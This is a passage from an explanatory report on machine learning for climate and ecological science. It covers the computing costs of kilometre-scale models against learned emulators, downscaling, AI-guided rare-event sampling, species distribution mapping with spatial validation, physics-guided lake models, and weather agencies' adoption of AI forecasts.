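Learning from other regions doesn't work for every process. Clouds respond both to warming and directly to carbon dioxide, and temperature and carbon dioxide have risen together, which makes the two effects hard to separate in past data. No region has twice today's carbon dioxide, so a network can't learn the direct effect from another place. CliMA calculates carbon dioxide's effect on radiation from physical equations, but it still has to learn how clouds mix with the surrounding air. Differences in how models represent this mixing are one of the main reasons that climate projections differ.

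## What does high resolution cost over long periods, and what do learned models save?

Modellers could avoid some of the guesswork about clouds by using a grid fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. This requires a grid spacing below about 5 km, whereas the global models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, typically use 50 to 100 km. The obstacle is the amount of computing required, which increases with both the detail of a simulation and the length of the period it covers.

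Halving the grid spacing $\Delta x$ doubles the number of columns in each horizontal direction, which makes four times as many. The time step $\Delta t$ also has to be about half as long, because a conventional solver becomes unstable if air or a pressure wave moves too far across a cell in one step. With the same number of vertical levels,

$$\text{work} \propto \frac{1}{(\Delta x)^2}\times\frac{1}{\Delta t} \propto \frac{1}{(\Delta x)^3}$$

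so half the spacing means about eight times the work, and going from 100 km to 1 km means about a million times. Real models come close to this. In ICON, a German and Swiss model, going from 10 km to 1.25 km multiplies the cells by 64 and cuts the atmosphere's time step from 75 to 10 seconds. That is 480 times the work, where the rule gives 512.

The rule works for one model at different resolutions, but not for comparing different models. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) reports measured energy use for 13 CMIP6 models. It ranged from 7 to 464 kWh per simulated year, with a median of 89, and had almost no correlation (0.11) with the amount of computation expected from resolution.

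Estimating the frequency of rare events multiplies the computing time again. In $N$ simulated years, an event with annual probability $p$ should occur about $Np$ times, and the relative error in its estimated frequency is roughly $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Seeing a once-in-1,000-years event ten times takes about 10,000 simulated years and still leaves an error of about 32%. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100,000 simulated years.

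### Kilometre-scale runs today

Several groups can now run global models at a resolution of a few kilometres. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran ICON with an ocean, vegetation and a carbon cycle on most of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. They compare it with SCREAM, an American atmospheric model. *SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from a Chinese weather company. In *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026) used ARP-GEM2, from Météo-France. The table compares these models with two learned models.

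| Model | Type | Grid spacing | Simulated years per day | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREAM | Physics-based | 3.25 km | 1.3 | 32,768 AMD graphics processors |
| ICON | Physics-based | 1.25 km | 0.40 | 20,480 Nvidia GH200 chips |
| SD3 | Physics-based | 1.5 km | 0.56 | 24,576 graphics processors |
| ARP-GEM2 | Physics-based | 2.6 km | 0.55 | 110 nodes of ordinary processors |
| ACE | Learned atmosphere | about 110 km | about 800 | One Nvidia A100 |
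| SamudrACE | Learned atmosphere and ocean | about 110 km | about 1,500 | One Nvidia H100 |

At ICON's speed, simulating 10,000 years would take 69 years on most of JUPITER. That estimate is optimistic, because Klocke and colleagues timed only three simulated hours and wrote no output. They didn't measure energy use, but each chip has a power limit of 680 watts, so the chips could use at most about 840 MWh per simulated year. With a tenth as many chips, ICON ran 4.5 times more slowly and the upper limit fell to about 370 MWh, which means much of the energy goes toward running faster. Colfescu and colleagues cite an estimate of 10.3 MWh per simulated year for another kilometre-scale model, or 103 GWh over 10,000 years.

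Liang and colleagues present SD3 as faster than ICON, but it ran on a coarser grid. At 1.25 km, SD3 would simulate about 119 days per day by the cube rule, compared with ICON's 146, and ICON simulated more of the Earth system. The evidence for SD3's sustained operation is stronger, since a version with 2.5 km spacing over China has produced two ten-day forecasts a day since 2021.

Saint-Martin and colleagues used ARP-GEM2 to simulate 1976 to 2099, which they believe is the longest global simulation at near-kilometre resolution. The run used about 2% of Météo-France's annual computing budget. At that rate, simulating 10,000 years would be demanding but feasible, taking the whole budget for roughly a year and a half.

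ARP-GEM2 saves computing time partly by taking long time steps and assuming hydrostatic balance. Liang and colleagues consider that assumption invalid at grid spacings below about 4 km, because air in storm clouds accelerates upwards too strongly. Even so, when Saint-Martin and colleagues compared ARP-GEM2 with 40 CMIP6 models on six variables, its average climate had some of the smallest errors. They concede that simulating 124 continuous years was not the best use of the computing time. They would have learned more about the uncertainty by simulating only a 20-year period at a chosen level of warming and repeating it with different sea temperatures.

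It is harder to say how much the extra computing improves accuracy. Across generations of climate models since 1995, Colfescu and colleagues found that an overall error index fell by 13.5% for each doubling of estimated computation. At that rate, halving the error takes 4.8 doublings, or 28 times the computation. The improvement reflects better science as well as finer grids, and it is uneven. The error in sea-level pressure fell 3.5-fold, but the error in precipitation fell by only 7%. Advocates of kilometre-scale models hope that simulating storms directly will improve simulated rainfall. We can't tell from these older models whether it will, because their grids were too coarse to simulate storms directly.

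### Where the learned models save

SamudrACE could simulate 10,000 years in about a week on one chip. Most of its advantage over ICON comes from its coarse grid, and a physics-based model would also run much faster at 110 km. A fairer comparison is between ACE2 and SHiELD, the physics-based model it imitates, at a similar resolution. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2 is about 130 times as fast as SHiELD and uses about 700 times less energy per simulated year. The energy figure is an estimate based on running times and the hardware's rated power.

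Learned models save computing resources mainly by doing fewer calculations. ACE2 divides the atmosphere into eight layers and simulates it in six-hour steps, while ICON at 1.25 km uses 90 levels and ten-second steps. SamudrACE's ocean component uses five-day steps, while the physics-based ocean model it originally learned from used 15-minute steps. After adjusting for the numbers of variables, levels and chips, Beucler and colleagues found that learned models looked far more efficient when compared by grid spacing alone. Accounting for the time step as well removed most of the difference.

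A learned component also saves less computation when the rest of the model stays conventional. Colfescu and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the atmosphere of the climate model EC-Earth with ACE2 reduced computation by only about half.

### When the saving begins

These figures leave out training. For weather models, Colfescu and colleagues estimated energy use from published running times and hardware because they found no published measurements. A five-day GraphCast forecast uses about 0.001 kWh, give or take a factor of ten. Training took about 2,900 kWh for GraphCast and 62,000 kWh for Pangu-Weather. Spread over a year of four forecasts a day, that adds about 2 kWh to each GraphCast forecast and about 42 kWh to each Pangu-Weather forecast, so training accounts for nearly all the energy.

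Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, conclude that learned weather models soon save more energy on forecasts than their training used. They estimate, in figures that Colfescu and colleagues quote, that a year of physics-based forecasts takes between 21 and 1,273 times as much energy as a year of learned ones, even with training counted. Even the low end implies that a learned model makes up for its training energy within three weeks. The estimate doesn't establish the total energy used in development, which includes failed designs and the production of the reanalysis.

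For a climate emulator, the simulations that supply the training data usually matter more than the training. Suppose the physics-based model uses $E_p$ per simulated year and the emulator uses $E_e$. If developers must first simulate $D$ years of training data and then spend $T$ on training, the emulator breaks even after

$$Y^* = \frac{D\,E_p + T}{E_p - E_e}$$

simulated years. Because $E_e$ is tiny, this is about $D + T/E_p$. SamudrACE learned from a 200-year simulation. The original ACE trained for two and a half days on four A100 chips, which is about 67 kWh at the power Colfescu and colleagues assumed for that chip. Taking these two figures with the median CMIP6 model's 89 kWh per year and a 700-fold saving in running energy, the emulator breaks even after about 201 years.

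Over 10,000 years, the physics-based model in this example would use 890 MWh. The emulator would use about 19 MWh, nearly all of it for the training simulation, which reduces the saving from 700-fold to about 47-fold. These numbers come from different models and only illustrate the scale. If the training simulation is already archived from other projects and its energy isn't counted, the emulator uses less energy in total than the physics-based model after about one simulated year.

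Learned models save less computation if developers need new training simulations for every climate driver, or have to retrain repeatedly to find a stable version. They save none if developers only want a 100-year projection and must first simulate 200 years of training data. Similarly, pre-training a foundation model saves computation only if enough later tasks use it.

Saint-Martin and colleagues know of no kilometre-scale simulation long enough to provide 200 years of training data. Developers therefore tend to train models on the fine detail separately, using shorter simulations or observations.

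### Adding detail afterwards

Downscaling starts from a coarse simulation and fills in the local detail. To train a network for this, developers take fine-grid data, average them onto a coarse grid and have the network recover the original. The task has no single answer. As in the earlier flood example, an average of 4 mm of rain over a 25 km cell could be drizzle everywhere or one violent storm. A network trained on squared error would blur the possibilities together. A generative model instead draws samples:

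$$x_{\text{fine}} \sim p_\theta(x_{\text{fine}} \mid x_{\text{coarse}}, z), \qquad C\,x_{\text{fine}} = x_{\text{coarse}}$$

Here $z$ is extra information such as land elevation, and $C$ averages the fine map back onto the coarse grid. The second condition keeps the total rain in each coarse cell unchanged. Beucler and colleagues describe one such system, CorrDiff, which first predicts a single fine map and then uses diffusion to add the variation that the coarse map can't determine.

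The position of a storm in any one of these maps is made up. This is harmless if users treat the map as one possibility among many and the storms have realistic sizes, strengths and frequencies. If those statistics are wrong, the detail is false, but the map can look just as sharp and convincing. Suppose a 4 mm average usually comes from 10 mm of rain over 40% of the cell today, but from 40 mm over 10% in a warmer climate. A network trained only on today's weather could keep producing the gentler rain. Its maps would still average exactly 4 mm, so they would pass the consistency check while understating the risk of flash floods.

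To catch this kind of error, researchers treat a fine-grid simulation of a warmer climate as the truth. They average it to a coarser grid, give the network only that version and compare its output with the original simulation. In CORDEX-ML-Bench, a benchmark of this kind, networks trained only on historical conditions could underestimate future changes, and adding warmer climates to the training data helped. Some networks also did well on the usual scores for image quality but comparatively poorly on climate statistics.

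Other checks detect particular faults. An energy spectrum shows whether the fine scales contain the right amount of variation, and tests on successive maps show whether storms move smoothly or appear and disappear abruptly. Researchers also compare the sizes and shapes of rain areas and the frequency of extremes, and check whether variables such as wind and rain are consistent with each other.

A network can pass all these tests and still fail on the output of a real climate model. In training, the coarse map is an exact average of the fine one, but a climate model's coarse map contains errors, and the network may add realistic detail without correcting them. GenFocal, another downscaling system, therefore corrects the coarse output before refining it. Beucler and colleagues caution that learned corrections are not clearly better than older statistical ones, which can match local distributions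 more closely but are worse at spatial patterns.

Some local changes may barely appear in the coarse simulation. ARP-GEM2 predicted changes in rainfall over small French islands that Saint-Martin and colleagues say would be difficult or impossible to anticipate from NorESM, the coarser model that supplied its sea temperatures. A downscaling network could learn such effects only from fine-grid simulations, so it reduces the number needed but still requires some.

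### Ten thousand members, or four hundred well-chosen ones

Fast emulators also make it possible to study rare events directly, by running a huge number of simulations. *Huge ensembles*, a two-part paper by Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025), uses spherical Fourier neural operators, the network design behind ACE, to generate a huge ensemble of hindcasts, which are forecasts started from past dates. In an ensemble of 10,000, an outcome with a one-in-1,000 chance should appear about ten times. But members that start from the same date show what could have happened in that season, so 10,000 of them are not equivalent to 10,000 years of climate.

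Rare-event sampling uses fewer runs. At set times, the program copies the runs that seem to be heading for the event and drops others, but it is hard to tell which runs are promising. Earlier studies of heat usually copied the runs that were already hot, which works for a hot season but not for a one-week heatwave that develops from a cool start.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used AI forecasts to choose which climate simulations to copy. PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model with a grid of about 2.8 degrees, simulated the weather. They started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and looked for extreme average temperatures in the week from 1 August, over France and, in a separate experiment, the US Midwest. Ten days before that week, five days before it and at its start, an emulator trained on 100 years of PlaSim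 output made 100 forecasts from each run, and the average forecast temperature was the run's score. Each copy received a slight disturbance in surface pressure so that it would develop differently.

Copying hot runs would exaggerate the chance of a heatwave, so each run also carries a weight. In the first round of selection, a run whose score is $s_i$ standard deviations above the average gets, on average, this many copies:

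$$n_i = \frac{e^{1.6\,s_i}}{\text{average of } e^{1.6\,s}\text{ over all runs}}$$

Each copy then counts as $1/n_i$ of a run. If the scores follow a bell curve, a run two standard deviations above average gets about seven copies, each counting as a seventh. An average run has a 28% chance of surviving and counts as 3.6 runs if it does. In both cases the expected total is still one run. Later rounds update the weights $W_i$ in the same spirit, and the probability of exceeding a temperature $a$ is

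$$\hat p_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i\,\mathbf{1}[A_i > a]$$

where $A_i$ is the week's average temperature in run $i$ and $N$ is 400. In one experiment over France, the program made many copies of a run that was cool on 27 July because the emulator had foreseen the heat, and the temperature then rose rapidly. A method based on current temperature would probably have dropped it.

PlaSim needs so little computing that Lancelin and colleagues could check their results against 50,000 ordinary runs. Over ten repetitions, the 400 steered runs gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The same number of unsteered runs was reliable only to about once in 50 years, and the older sampling method only to about once in 100 years.

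Ordinary simulation would have needed more than 100 times as many runs to produce as many examples of once-in-10,000-years heat as the method did. The estimated probability became more precise by a similar factor in the Midwest, but in France the gain peaked at a factor of about 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues suspect that soil moisture explains the regional difference. PlaSim simulates soil moisture, but the emulator doesn't take it as an input, and the emulator's early forecasts of extreme heat were worse in France.

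The speed-ups also leave out the emulator's computing time. Each run covered 37 days, but its forecasts added up to about 3,600 emulated days. The emulator was about ten times as fast as PlaSim, so the forecasts would take nearly ten times as long as the runs they guided, and a 100-fold gain would shrink to about tenfold. With an emulator 10,000 times as fast as the physics-based model, the forecasts would add only about 1% to the computing time. The method should therefore help most with computationally demanding models, which need it most, although Lancelin and colleagues have yet to show this with such a model.

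The return periods also need careful reading, because every run began from the same weather on 2 July. For France, Lancelin and colleagues chose the 2 July that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data. "Once in 10,000 years" therefore means once in 10,000 repeats of that summer. Starting the simulations in spring would bring the figure closer to its ordinary meaning.

### A cheap way to be precisely wrong

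More simulations reduce only one kind of error. If a model's own probability of an event differs from the true one by $b$, the expected squared error of an estimate from $N$ independent runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the variation from run to run. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the first doesn't. Suppose that a heatwave has a true chance of 0.1% a year and a biased emulator gives it 0.2%. With 50,000 runs, the estimate would be about 0.20%, with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. It would look very precise, and the truth would lie five standard errors away.

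Lancelin and colleagues also drew 50,000 summers directly from the emulator, starting from the same weather, and compared them with the 50,000 from PlaSim. The emulator got the average and variability of temperature wrong, and its return periods were inaccurate even on a scale of decades. In France it was right for a return period of about 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross the correct one at that point.

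The same emulator worked well as a guide because it only chose which PlaSim runs to continue. Poor choices make the estimate noisier, but the weights keep it centred on PlaSim's probability. Sampling a physics-based model is therefore safer than sampling an emulator directly, at least until the emulator has passed a comparable test on rare events.

Neither method corrects errors in the physics-based model. Lancelin and colleagues don't claim that PlaSim's rarest heatwaves match the Earth's, and the model's sea temperatures repeat the same cycle every year. SHiELD produces too many very hot days, and applying rare-event sampling to it would estimate that inflated frequency faster and with smaller error bars. A fine grid doesn't remove the problem either. ARP-GEM2 takes its sea temperatures from NorESM, so its global warming closely follows that model's, and Saint-Martin and colleagues acknowledge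 that a single simulation can't show how far another model would disagree. Some of the computing saved on each run is therefore better used to run a second physics-based model than to run more copies of the first.

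## Can ecological predictions be trusted where observations are few?

The ERA5 dataset can fill the gaps between weather observations because physical laws link one place and one variable to another. If nobody measured the wind over a stretch of ocean, nearby pressure readings still narrow down what it was. Ecologists have no such dataset, because no equation links the beetle population of an unvisited valley to that of the next one.

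Most records of where species live come from volunteers. *SAGE* (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for maps of plant species, cites an estimate that fewer than 7% of the Earth's 5 km grid cells contain even one record. The records cluster in rich countries and near roads, and people report a striking flower more readily than a grass. *OCELOT* (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model of where 100,000 species live. Its training data include 20.9 million records of the most common species and 132 records of the rarest.

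Volunteers also rarely report what they didn't find. Van Merriënboer and colleagues write the rate of sightings of species $s$ at place $x$ as

$$\lambda_s(x) = \alpha_s(x)\,e(x)$$

where $\alpha_s$ measures how common the species is and $e$ measures how hard people looked. Zero sightings could mean that the habitat is unsuitable or that nobody went there. Dividing by the sightings of all species cancels the effort:

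$$\frac{\lambda_s(x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j(x)} = \frac{\alpha_s(x)}{\sum_j \alpha_j(x)}$$

The result is only a species' share of the expected records. If an orchid's share in a valley is 2%, that figure isn't the chance that the orchid grows there. The cancellation also wrongly assumes that people notice every species equally well.

Carbon exchange and lake oxygen are easier to measure, but only at a few sites. A tower can record the carbon dioxide passing between the air and the forest around it, and each lake needs its own sensors. The laws describing these processes are also less exact. In *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024) explain that conventional lake models handle heat and water well, but that scientists understand the processes behind oxygen and algae less well. One such model has several hundred parameters to calibrate for each lake, but most lakes have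 few measurements for this.

### Sixty-four numbers for every patch of land

Google's AlphaEarth model summarises a year of satellite and other data for each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers, called an embedding. Places with similar vegetation, seasons and terrain tend to get similar numbers. Google has published the embeddings for 2017 to 2024, so users don't have to run the model themselves. To map oil palm, for example, a user looks up the embeddings for places with known land cover and trains a small classifier on them.

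In *AlphaEarth Foundations*, Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) tested a foundation model with different numbers of labelled examples on 15 tasks, including mapping crops, land cover and tree types. With dozens to hundreds of examples per class, its error was on average 24% lower than that of the next-best method. With ten examples per class it was 10% lower, and with one example 4% lower. The model's advantage shrank in these tests as labels became scarcer, although foundation models are supposed to help most when data are scarce.

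Other tests give mixed results. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026), the embeddings reached an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.51–0.62 for hand-designed features. They also did better in all five counties when the researchers withheld each county from training. But *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) describes a study of forest biomass in the Las Piedras River basin in which simple indices calculated from satellite colours did better than AlphaEarth.

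### Why neighbours flatter a model

Two forest plots 100 metres apart usually share their soil, climate and history. If researchers split their plots at random into training and test sets, most test plots will have a close neighbour in the training set. A model can then score well by matching test plots to their neighbours, without learning anything that applies in another region. Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) warned that ignoring this kind of structure makes prediction errors look much smaller than they are.

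In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data. Their training data came from an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. The model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass in an ordinary test, but it explained almost none when they kept the test sites away from the training sites.

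A study of Romania's Făgăraș Mountains applied the same kind of check to foundation models. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) started with 1,016 parcels of forest that experts had confirmed as virgin or nearly so, and 3,837 younger or disturbed ones. They first measured how far the resemblance between places extends, using the semivariogram:

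$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\bigl[(z(x+h)-z(x))^2\bigr]$$

Here $z$ is a property of the land, such as its elevation, and $h$ is the distance between two places. The value rises with distance and levels off where places stop resembling each other. It levelled off at about 6.7 km for the old-growth labels and at 16–21 km for elevation.

They then divided the parcels into six large blocks and tested the models on each block after training them on the other five. All the models received data on terrain and the distance to roads and paths. Three also received satellite data: one used ordinary measurements from the Sentinel satellites, one used AlphaEarth's embeddings, and one used the embeddings of TESSERA, a similar model with 128 numbers per pixel. In a stricter version of the test, they removed every training parcel within 10 km of the test block.

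Each model's score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged parcels that are old-growth, and recall is the share of old-growth parcels that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1, and one with no skill scores 0.21 here.

| Input data | Separate blocks | Separate blocks and a 10 km gap |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and access only | about 0.55 | about 0.48 |
| With Sentinel measurements | about 0.76 | about 0.69 |
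| With AlphaEarth | about 0.76 | about 0.70 |
| With TESSERA | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Parcels on either side of a block boundary can still be neighbours, so blocks alone weren't enough. Adding a gap between blocks cut TESSERA's lead over the Sentinel measurements from 0.08 to 0.04 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11). That interval is consistent with no advantage, but also with one as large as before. Satellite data of any kind clearly helped, even with the gap.

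The gap also left less training data, but this can't explain most of the drop, since removing half of the parcels at random lowered the scores by less than 0.04. A control model given only each parcel's map coordinates lost all its skill once the gap reached about 9 km, so at shorter distances location alone had helped to classify parcels.

Embeddings can reveal a location even without coordinates. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to predict the locations of 284 European solar farms. Predictions from AlphaEarth embeddings were off by 180 km on average, compared with about 390 km for a Sentinel pixel and 1,350 km for random guesses. A crop classifier could therefore learn which crops are common in a region instead of what they look like. But 180 km is too coarse to explain an effect that fades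 within 10 km, and Ratsakatika and colleagues also doubt that location information in the embeddings caused TESSERA's lead.

### When a spatial test is too harsh

Some statisticians reject these tests as a measure of a map's accuracy. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) argues that they have no theoretical basis for that use. If most of the map lies close to training sites, testing only at distant sites will overstate the map's error.

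Suppose a biomass map is wrong by 20 tonnes per hectare within 5 km of a training site and by 60 elsewhere. If 90% of the map is within 5 km of a training site, the average error is 24 tonnes per hectare. A random split would give an estimate of about 20, much closer than the 60 from a spatial test with a wide gap between training and test sites. If only 10% of the map is that close, the average error is 56, and the spatial test is more accurate. Even according to the 2021 paper, random splits fail when the sites are clustered, as ecological sites usually are.

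One way to test a map's predictions is to choose sites at random from the whole map and measure them. This gives an unbiased estimate of their accuracy without any assumptions about how places resemble each other. But many of the chosen sites would be on remote mountains or private land. Nowosad and Meyer (2026) note that researchers agree random sampling is ideal but disagree about what to do when it isn't possible.

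The most sensible rule is to test a model under conditions like those in which it will be used. Ratsakatika and colleagues used the 10 km gap when comparing kinds of satellite data, to find out which would work in new landscapes. To map the rest of the Făgăraș Mountains, where the unlabelled parcels lie among labelled ones, they chose the model that did best without the gap.

### Species where nobody has looked

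A stricter spatial test made OCELOT look more impressive, unlike the embedding model in Romania. Van Merriënboer and colleagues withheld blocks of land up to about 600 km across and had the model rank places within them by how likely each species was to occur there. On their scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version given only coordinates scored 0.076. Adding conventional climate data raised this to 0.083, and adding AlphaEarth's embeddings instead raised it to 0.115, a 51% improvement over coordinates alone.

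Adding the embeddings barely changed the scores on three standard benchmarks. One score rose from 86.2 to 86.4, and the others fell by about half a point and one point. These benchmarks either test places close to existing records or use coarse range maps, so coordinates alone are nearly enough. Earlier researchers had concluded from such tests that environmental data add little. Still, a score of 0.115 is much closer to chance than to perfection, though it is a strict score that counts only the top 500 places for each species.

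OCELOT also shares information between related species. It represents each one as the sum of a species part, a genus part and a family part, so a sighting of one violet species slightly adjusts the predictions for the others. For rare species this raised the score from 0.072 to 0.075, a real but tiny gain. *Earth Science Foundation Models* describes another approach that combines sightings with written descriptions of a species' habitat. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* (2026) found that complex learned encodings of location were generally best, but that simple transformations of the coordinates also worked well, particularly with very few sightings.

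Arens and colleagues trained models on volunteers' records of 5,771 plant species and tested them on 53,336 survey plots where botanists had listed every species present, so unlisted species were truly absent. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a place with the species above a place without it. Random forests, trained separately for each species, scored 85.9%, and the best neural network, trained on all the species together, scored 85.8%. On rarely recorded species, the network scored slightly higher than the random forests in well-sampled regions (87.9% against 87.7%) but slightly lower in poorly sampled regions (86.5% against 86.6%).

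The network's score depended far more on how the researchers made up for the lack of absence records than on the network's design. The network scored 80.1% when they used random points on land as stand-ins for absences, and 85.5% when they used places where people had recorded other species, because this corrects for people looking in some places more than others. Changing the network's design moved the score by about half a point.

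### A forecaster for European wildlife

*BioAnalyst* (Trantas, Mensio and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a weather foundation model. Much of its design comes from Aurora, but each step is a month instead of six hours. Its pre-training data cover Europe from 2000 to 2020 on a grid of about 28 km, with 113 values in each cell, including climate, soil, vegetation and the distributions of 28 species.

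To adapt BioAnalyst, Trantas and colleagues froze its original parameters, added small trainable parts and used records of 500 plant species from 2017 to 2020 to predict their distributions in 2021. They did the same with Aurora, whose original training included no species data. BioAnalyst's F1 score was 0.996 and Aurora's was 0.995. The researchers describe Aurora as marginally worse, but its RMSE was lower (0.501 against 0.528). Both models also predicted plants across most of the sea, and the researchers masked these areas out of the maps. A forecast that simply repeated 2020 would have been a useful comparison, since plant distributions change little in a year.

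The forecasts of whole communities are easier to interpret. For these they used the Sørensen similarity

$$S = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the set of species predicted in a cell and $B$ is the set observed there. If a model predicts ten species, ten are present and three are on both lists, $S$ is 0.3. BioAnalyst averaged 0.31. Trantas and colleagues call this strong, which seems generous.

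BioAnalyst does not estimate its uncertainty. It reproduced declines in some species' records, but Trantas and colleagues caution that these may partly reflect changes in how much people were looking. Even a model that forecast the records perfectly would include declines that occurred only because people looked less.

### Where a map applies

The old-growth model has learned from one mountain range, and a conservation agency might want to use it across the Carpathians. The area of applicability is the part of a map where conditions resemble the training data closely enough for the test scores to be relevant. Ratsakatika and colleagues calculated a dissimilarity index for each place $x$:

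$$\mathrm{DI}(x) = \frac{\min_i d(x,x_i)}{\bar d}$$

The distance $d$ is measured in input values, such as slope and the embedding numbers, not in kilometres. Inputs with more influence on the model's predictions get more weight. The numerator is the distance to the most similar training place $x_i$, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training places.

To set the cut-off, they calculated the same index for every training place, comparing each one only with those in other blocks, and took the highest value that wasn't an outlier. A place below this cut-off differs from the training data no more than the places used to test the model did. By this measure, the model applies to 98% of the forest in the Făgăraș Mountains and 65% of all Carpathian forest, but only 18% of Carpathian forest below 400 metres. Those lowland forests are a good place to collect new labels.

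The index can't show that the model is right inside the area. Two forests could have the same slope, distance from a road and embedding but different histories. Ratsakatika and colleagues also didn't test the model outside the Făgăraș Mountains.

Researchers often make a separate uncertainty map by retraining a model many times on resampled data and plotting how much the predictions differ at each place. Ratsakatika and colleagues retrained their model 1,000 times to put a range on their estimate of the total area of old-growth forest, which was 55,025 hectares (range 39,124 to 62,515). They also turned the model's raw scores into probabilities and compared these with the share of labelled parcels that were old-growth. The average gap was 2 percentage points and the largest was 13.6.

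These gaps are probably underestimated, because the researchers checked the probabilities on the same parcels they had used to fit them. The labels also leave out most of the hard cases. A forest that looked undisturbed and had a recorded age of 120 years got no label unless experts had confirmed it as virgin, so nobody knows whether a predicted probability of 60% is accurate for such forests. Conformal prediction wouldn't solve this, because it relies on errors measured in places that someone has checked.

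### Teaching a network that lakes conserve heat

A network trained on a few temperature readings from a lake can fit them all and still predict impossible temperatures on other days. Knowledge-guided learning adds a known law to the training. For heat, the loss could be

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{readings}}(\hat T - T)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{\text{all days}}\max\bigl(0,\;|\Delta \hat U - F| - \tau\bigr)$$

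The first term is the ordinary error on the $N$ readings. In the second, $\Delta\hat U$ is the change in the lake's heat that the predicted temperatures imply, $F$ is the heat that entered through the surface that day, $D$ is the number of days, $\tau$ is a tolerance and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

A lake 10 metres deep that gains an average of 100 watts per square metre over a day warms by about 0.2°C. If the network predicts 1°C of warming, the energy term in its loss function penalises the error even if nobody took a reading. With 20 readings a year, the term that compares predictions with readings covers at most 20 days, while the energy term covers all 365, so the method should help most where observations are few.

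The penalty rules out only physically impossible predictions. A lake with warm water above cold can hold as much heat as an evenly mixed one, so the heat balance can't be used to distinguish them. Developers can also pre-train the network on simulations from a conventional lake model, so that it learns roughly how the lake is layered before it is trained on real measurements. Yu and colleagues report that combining recurrent networks with parts of conventional lake models has improved predictions of long-term trends.

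Energy is always conserved, but the penalty can still use inaccurate numbers. Developers have to estimate $F$ from the weather, and a simple estimate ignores streams, groundwater and heat from the lake bed. If the estimate is 20 watts per square metre too high all summer and nothing offsets the error, the penalty pushes the network towards predicting a lake almost 4°C too warm after 90 days. Biased rainfall data cause the same problem in hybrid river models. A wider tolerance reduces this effect but allows more physically impossible predictions.

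For oxygen, the balance is

$$\Delta O = \text{exchange with the air} + \text{photosynthesis} - \text{respiration}$$

if streams add and remove little. This is also true, but the last two terms depend on algae and bacteria that few people measure. If developers take these terms from a conventional model, they teach the network that model's mistakes. If they let the network choose the values itself, it can make almost any oxygen prediction balance. The law is therefore least useful for the part of the lake that scientists understand least.

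### Drought and die-off

A severe drought can kill trees that have survived decades of ordinary dry summers. Some die years later, and whether a tree survives depends on factors that satellites measure poorly, such as root depth and insect attacks.

None of the species and forest models above has been shown to forecast a die-off. OCELOT produces a single map that doesn't change with time. Arens and colleagues merged plant surveys from different years, and the Romanian map describes one year. BioAnalyst forecasts month by month, but its published scores are averages over species and places, with no separate result for a drought. Carbon exchange also needs its own test, because a model could map the biomass of a healthy forest accurately and still miss the point at which drought turns the forest from a carbon sink into a carbon source.

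A direct test would be to withhold every forest that suffered a die-off from a model's training data, then check whether the model predicts the deaths. The test would also need to include forests that survived the same drought, to measure how often the model raises false alarms. Researchers ran a similar experiment when they removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data.

Users could check the area of applicability to see whether a drought is outside the range of a model's training data, but only if the inputs include something like soil moisture. The ACE2 emulator does not include soil moisture, so projections that take their future weather from it would lack that input.

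## What do forecasters and agencies need before they rely on a model?

A weather agency can adopt an AI model while keeping its physics-based one. ECMWF and NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, both run AI forecasts alongside their physics-based systems. NOAA estimates that the AI version of its global model uses 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based version, GFS, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). NOAA still planned to upgrade GFS in October 2026. The UK Met Office worked with Google DeepMind on cyclone forecasting. One of the correction studies described earlier blended ECMWF's AI ensemble with the Met Office's physics-based one.

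Weather agencies still issue the warnings. Google DeepMind publishes its forecasts online but refers users to their national weather service for anything official. In the US, specialists at the National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service, compare many models and write one official hurricane forecast every six hours. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that the center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025 (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast.

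### DeepMind's hurricane model on trial

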